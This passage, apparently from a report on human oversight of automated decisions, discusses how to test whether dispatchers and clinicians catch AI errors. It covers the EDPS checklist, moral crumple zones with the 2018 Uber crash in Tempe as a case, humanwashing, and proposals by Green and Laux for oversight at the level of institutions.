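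When the model showed no prediction for a condition, clinicians may have assumed the condition was absent, although Jabbour and colleagues had checked that the clinicians understood the message. The predictions still on the screen may also have made them more likely to think of the other conditions. A dispatcher who sees no ranking might similarly assume that nothing is urgent. A real system also could not choose which advice to hide as well as researchers who already knew the right answers.

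*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) also examined fairness, using hospital records to simulate clinicians working with AI. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, withholding its poor predictions improved on the clinicians' accuracy without making decisions less fair. When the clinicians were more accurate, the combination still predicted outcomes better than they did alone, but the clinicians alone were fairer, according to the study's preprint. In that case, using the AI would benefit patients' health but make their treatment less equal. The simulation had to assume how clinicians respond to advice, and the experiment with the 259 clinicians shows that hiding a prediction can itself change their decisions.

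### Practising on known errors

Overseers can learn what a bad output looks like by practising on known errors. A general warning about automation bias does not teach them this. For example, a dispatcher could listen to 50 old calls that the software misheard and find out after each one whether she caught the mistake.

Direct evidence on aids for the overseer is scarce. *Check the box!*, an experiment on hiring, compared several ways of reducing automation bias and found that people who verified the system's output less thoroughly made worse decisions. BrainFacts reports that showing separate ratings for each applicant instead of one overall score helped. Telling people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. The experiment measured the quality of decisions, so it does not show whether the aids protected applicants' equal treatment.

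Training of this kind could also lead the dispatcher to reject sound rankings. If half of the practice calls contain an error, she may come to expect errors. The service could reduce this risk by ending the course with a long run of ordinary calls and telling her about her false alarms as well as her misses.

### Checklists and experiments

An aid that worked for doctors may fail in a control room, so the service needs to test whether its own oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

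A checklist is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but an organisation can satisfy every item and still have overseers who catch almost no errors. The list could also grow indefinitely, as people add more skills or limits on working hours. Experiments provide evidence of how well overseers perform, but they need people who know how to run them, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, for example whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

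Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could find a justification afterwards for whatever it had done. Small companies might instead avoid AI because they cannot tell what the law requires.

### A test for the control room

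The ambulance service could test its dispatchers with simulated calls, so that no patient depends on the result. Actors would record the calls, and a panel of doctors, crew members and patients' representatives would agree on the right level for each. The service would then insert 100 wrong rankings of each kind and 400 sound ones for comparison. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* requires this comparison because a person who objects to everything would also catch every error.

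The table shows invented results.

| Interest | Inserted error | Errors caught (of 100) | Sound rankings spoiled (of 400) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Possible heart attack at level B | 70 | 20 | 2.17 |
| Safety | Minor injury at level A on icy roads | 40 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Equal treatment | Possible heart attack at level B because the software misheard an accent | 55 | 48 | 1.30 |

The dispatchers caught 55% of the errors overall, but the separate rows show differences that a single score would hide. They caught the smallest share of the safety errors, mainly because they were reluctant to lower a ranking. They caught more of the errors on calls from people with foreign accents, but on those calls they were worst at telling bad rankings from good ones. A clearer rule on when to lower a ranking might solve the first problem, while the second requires better audio or more time.

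The results also have a margin of error. For the 70 health errors caught, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.70 ± 0.09,

or 61% to 79%. With only 20 inserted errors, the same hit rate would have an interval of 50% to 90%, which is too wide to separate a good dispatcher from a poor one. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 320 errors. If the service pools the results of ten dispatchers who differ a lot in ability, the interval for the service as a whole is wider than the formula suggests.

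To test equal treatment more directly, actors could record the same symptoms in two accents, and the service could assign the versions to dispatchers at random. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this method with 50 American doctors. Each watched a video of either a white man or a Black woman with chest pain, so the trial could examine whether the patient's identity changed decisions as well as how AI advice did. If dispatchers caught 70% of 100 errors in one accent and 60% of 100 in the other, the difference would be 10 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 23. The service would need several hundred errors in each accent to be confident of a gap that size.

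Next, the service compares outcomes with and without the overseer. It already knows what the software alone would do with the simulated calls. As in the earlier example, it can weight a missed emergency at 9 and a needless level A response at 3. In the health row, the 70 corrections avoid 630 units of harm and the 20 spoiled rankings cause 60, so the dispatchers appear to do far more good than harm.

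That conclusion depends on the test's error rate of one in five. At the earlier example's 2% rate, dispatchers with the same test results would correct 14 rankings and spoil 49 per 1,000 calls. Their overrides would then cause 147 units of harm and avoid 126.

Simulated calls cannot show what happens to patients, so the service could introduce the software in different control rooms in random order and compare missed heart attacks, crashes and waiting times by accent. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracking how often staff go along with wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long their checks take, and setting limits in advance that trigger a response when crossed. They acknowledge there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

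### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool of about 40 items for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS states that it did not design the checklist for formal assessments of compliance. The table sorts the items by whether they need a measurement of results or a record of a procedure.

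| Subject | Items that measure results | Items that record procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | None | Written roles, analysis of the causes of failures, a new look at oversight after each update |
| Training and expertise | None | Lessons on the system's limits and on automation bias, practice with known failures, a list of required skills |
| Engagement | Error detection rate, override frequency, effect on the quality of decisions | Regular reports to management, training for top managers |
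| Explanations and feedback | None | Plain summaries, confidence scores, routes of appeal |
| Two overseers | How often overseers agree | Independent checks of high-stakes decisions, a way to resolve disagreements |
| Critical awareness | Regular tests of decisions without the system | Rotation between tasks |
| Authority and time | None | A written power to override, a right to stop the system without reprisal, workload limits, rest after demanding decisions |
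| Screen design | Average reaction time | Usability tests, accessible override buttons, hiding unnecessary personal data |
| Audits and samples | Analysis of recorded overrides | Internal and independent audits, samples with different outcomes |
| Attention | Accuracy and speed on inserted anomalies | Regular insertion of anomalies |

Most items record procedures, and many of these are still worthwhile because overseers who lack time or authority cannot do the job. Inserting anomalies is the most useful item for testing oversight, because the organisation knows which outputs are wrong and can count how many its overseers catch.

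Even the items on results cover only whether an organisation takes a measurement, so an institution whose overseers catch 20% of errors could tick the same boxes as one whose overseers catch 90%. The list does not explicitly include a false alarm rate, and it has no item for separate results on health, safety and equal treatment. An institution could fix this by writing the measured figure beside each box, along with a minimum that it had set in advance.

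The EDPS says that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### Limits of testing

Tests contain far more errors than ordinary work, because otherwise they would take too long. At a real error rate of 2%, the dispatchers would need 15,000 simulated calls to encounter 300 errors. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, so a hit rate of 70% in a test with many errors may overstate the share they would catch in ordinary work. Sánchez similarly notes that the figures from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues do not apply directly to a working clinic.

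Researchers can reweight a study's results to reflect a lower cancer rate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* included 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer, and reweighted its results to a cancer rate of 0.6%. It estimated that screening with AI as the first reader would recall 20.8% of women, of whom only 2.7% would have cancer. Reweighting cannot show how radiologists would behave if they saw cancer in one of every 167 women instead of almost one in two.

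When a test concerns fundamental rights, the organisers may not agree on the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that a system cannot satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. The panel for the control room could choose a standard before the test, such as equal levels for equal symptoms, and also report the results under a rival one. Leaving out every disputed call would make scoring easier but remove the decisions in which the dispatcher's judgement matters most.

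People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. A dispatcher who expects planted errors will probably listen more closely than she would at the end of an ordinary night shift. The trial with the chest-pain videos avoided part of this problem because doctors were told that it concerned AI advice, but not that it also examined the patient's race and sex. An ambulance service could tell dispatchers that it will test them during the year, but not on which day or with what type of error.

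Planting errors in real work would come closer to normal conditions, but the EDPS's checklist allows it only where it harms neither the people affected nor the operators' performance. A welfare office can mix a fictitious claim in with real ones and remove it before it is paid. In a control room, a fictitious call occupies a dispatcher while a real caller may be waiting, so the service would have to limit such calls to quiet hours, when dispatchers have the most time to catch the error.

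## Who is held responsible, and what people believe about human review

An ambulance service that tests its dispatchers will find that they miss some errors. If one of those errors kills a patient, people will ask who was responsible. The log will show that the dispatcher had 20 seconds and a button to change the call's priority level. It probably won't show who set the 20-second limit or how many calls she had to handle that night.

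### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, although managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

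Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

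Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician's only sign of the malfunction was patients' reports of pain. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. She expects blame to fall on operators mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

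Elish accepts that people have to answer for accidents, because machines cannot. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's. Her article covers public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. She chose the accidents to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often operators are unfairly blamed.

### The safety driver's job in Tempe

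The article opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car and divided these tasks between them. It then gave all the tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

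The investigators found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put a phone. But her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

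Uber had a camera facing the driver but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### The last six seconds

The table combines the car's data with video of the driver.

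| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
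| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for jaywalking, although drivers told investigators they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

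Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

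An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death too. The car was travelling at about 19.8 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is an assumption, and the hardest braking that police thought the road allowed (0.92 g), the stopping distance is

19.8 × 1.5 + 19.8² / (2 × 0.92 × 9.81) ≈ 51 metres.

The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when the software first detected her, and investigators concluded that the driver, Vasquez, had a clear line of sight from that moment. The alert sounded when the car was less than four metres away. Vasquez could have stopped in time if she had already been watching the road, but not if she relied on the alert.

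### How the cases ended

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The board does not assign blame, so this was not a finding of guilt. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also called long periods of distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation.

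In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned that this did not exonerate the company (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

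The criminal cases fit Elish's argument, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the machine. But Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a working brake, a clear view and enough time, and Uber's rules banned phone use. Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, she had the power to prevent the crash and could have had the knowledge. Her self-control is harder to judge, because Uber had given her a monotonous job and hardly checked how she was coping. She was responsible for looking away, and Uber was responsible for relying mainly on one person's attention to protect against faults it expected in an experimental system.

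An article in The Parliament Magazine used the Uber crash to argue that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory. An hour of the recordings Uber already had might have shown how often its driver looked down, without the need for an elaborate test.

### What people think of a brief review

Beliefs about human control also influence whether people accept a decision before anything goes wrong. People tend to consider a machine's judgment less fair than a human judge's. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants to test whether human review closes this gap.

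Study participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Human review removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny.

The gap closed completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals, who may have been less confident that a reviewer would correct an unfair recommendation. Such doubt would have some basis, since Virginia's judges spared Black defendants jail or prison less often than white defendants with similar scores. A court that looked only at average approval could miss well-founded doubts like these.

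The result also gives institutions little incentive to pay for careful review. Suppose a court decides 10,000 bail cases a year. Reviewing each recommendation would take about 167 hours in total at one minute per case, or 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per case. If the public considers both equally fair, public opinion gives the court no reason to spend the extra 2,333 hours.

The experiments measured perceptions, so they do not show whether human review made any decision more accurate or more just. Closing the gap means only that people considered the reviewed decision as fair as a human one, and they might not consider a human one very fair. Survey participants may also care less about how long a judge looked at a file than a defendant who has spent a night in jail.

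European lawmakers want oversight partly to build trust. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that reducing risks through oversight should make people more willing to use AI, which is one of the AI Act's aims. If a token review earns as much trust as a thorough one, an organisation can achieve that aim without reducing any risk.

### Humanwashing

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the practice to greenwashing, in which companies use flattering language to hide the environmental harm they do.

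They largely blame the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, the loop is a real path. Sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, and engineers can give a person a place on that path. A system that assesses loan applications usually has no such path, because the decision does not return to the sources of the data. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed. An organisation can therefore say an employee is in the loop when she receives information but has no real control.

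Wilson and colleagues add that the law can reward vague claims of human involvement. The GDPR's limits, for example, apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If there is no evident effect, they consider it likely to be humanwashing. The questions are useful, but the conclusion is too quick, because many organisations have never measured what their overseers achieve, and some of those overseers may be good at the job. Wilson and colleagues argue a position and do not count how often humanwashing occurs. They propose surveying overseers and closely observing their daily work to find out what overseers do.

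### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a co-author of the experiment on loans and pretrial detention, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). He found that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the harm.

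Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy a program that wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims. If the program worked alone, the agency would have to defend that figure. If the law only requires an official to check each rejection, the agency can say that officials will catch the mistakes. If they caught only a fifth of them, the agency would still wrongly reject 4% of valid claims, but it would have complied with the law.

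Green proposes replacing this kind of policy with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then have to submit this justification for democratic review by the public, and could adopt the system only if it won approval. An ambulance service, for example, would have to publish results like those of the simulated-call test before buying the software.

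His claim about people's abilities is too general. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County followed the score less when it was wrong, and the judge in Wisconsin improved on the risk score. But these exceptions only slightly weaken the proposal, because an agency with overseers like these could present the evidence and go ahead.

A stronger objection is that the proposal could protect bad existing practice. Dispatchers without software also misjudge calls, and nobody has to prove that they work well before they start a shift. If a better system takes two years to approve, patients are worse off during the delay. The agency should therefore compare the new arrangement with its current practice as well as with the software alone. Approval could also become a formality if a busy council rushes through the agency's report, as a tired official might with a debt notice.

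In experiments by Chen and colleagues, minimal human involvement made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, which supports part of Green's second point. The experiments do not show that governments buy worse systems as a result. To test that, researchers would have to compare what agencies buy with and without a rule on human oversight.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Green also sets out a case for human judgement based on individual justice, due process and dignity. Individual justice requires someone to consider a person's own circumstances, which may differ from those of the average person with the same data. Due process includes the chance to be heard and to contest the result. The argument from dignity is that someone facing a serious decision deserves the attention of a person who can understand what it means for them. Unlike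 a program, an official can also explain a decision, answer questions about it and lose their job over it.

These reasons can justify a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a program alone decides 20 of 1,000 benefit claims wrongly, and an official working with it decides 22 wrongly. A society could reasonably accept two more mistakes so that every claimant gets a hearing. If the official made 80 mistakes, 60 more claimants would get a wrong decision, which is much harder to defend. For a patient having a heart attack, how quickly the ambulance arrives matters far more than whether a person chose which one to send.

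None of these reasons supports a token review. An official who never opens a claimant's letter has not heard him, and he cannot contest a decision before someone who has no power to change it. The experiments suggest that he may still consider the process fair, which makes a token review worse, because he may not complain about a decision that somebody could have corrected.

Making an official answerable can also create a moral crumple zone if the official has little power. A dispatcher can explain why she accepted a level B, but she cannot give herself more time or improve the transcription. The service could make a senior manager answerable for how much time dispatchers get and how good the transcription is. After the frightened man's call, that manager could hear his complaint, explain what went wrong and order a change. The person who hears complaints doesn't have to be the one who watches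 the screen, because many of the human reasons for involving a person apply after the decision, when there is time to listen.

### Building distrust into institutions

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because elections, courts and limited terms of office guard against bad officials. Laux derives six principles, which the table applies to the ambulance service.

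| Principle | Possible use in the control room |
|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether dispatchers catch the software's errors |
| Periodic mandates | Change the outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have a panel review disputed cases |
| Limited powers | Let different bodies run the service, audit it and hear appeals |
| Accountability before courts and other bodies | Let patients and families challenge decisions |
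| Transparency | Publish error rates for health, safety and equal treatment |

Laux acknowledges that the principles can conflict. A new auditor has less reason to please the company to win another contract, but needs time to learn the system. Groups can correct individual mistakes or amplify them. He also doubts that the AI Act's requirement for two people to check biometric matches makes judgements more competent, because two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their views. He would add a third person if the aim is more competent judgement.

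He largely agrees with Green that agencies should justify their systems with evidence, but warns that a precise number in a written justification could hide disagreement about standards of fairness. Reporting the simulated-call results under two standards would reduce this risk.

Laux's proposal is theoretical and meant mainly for public institutions. It also needs a safeguard against the problem Elish describes. If a service distrusts only its dispatchers, it will record every click they make and little about anyone else, so investigators will find plenty of evidence against the dispatchers after an accident. The service should also record staffing decisions, warnings from dispatchers and faults the provider already knew about.
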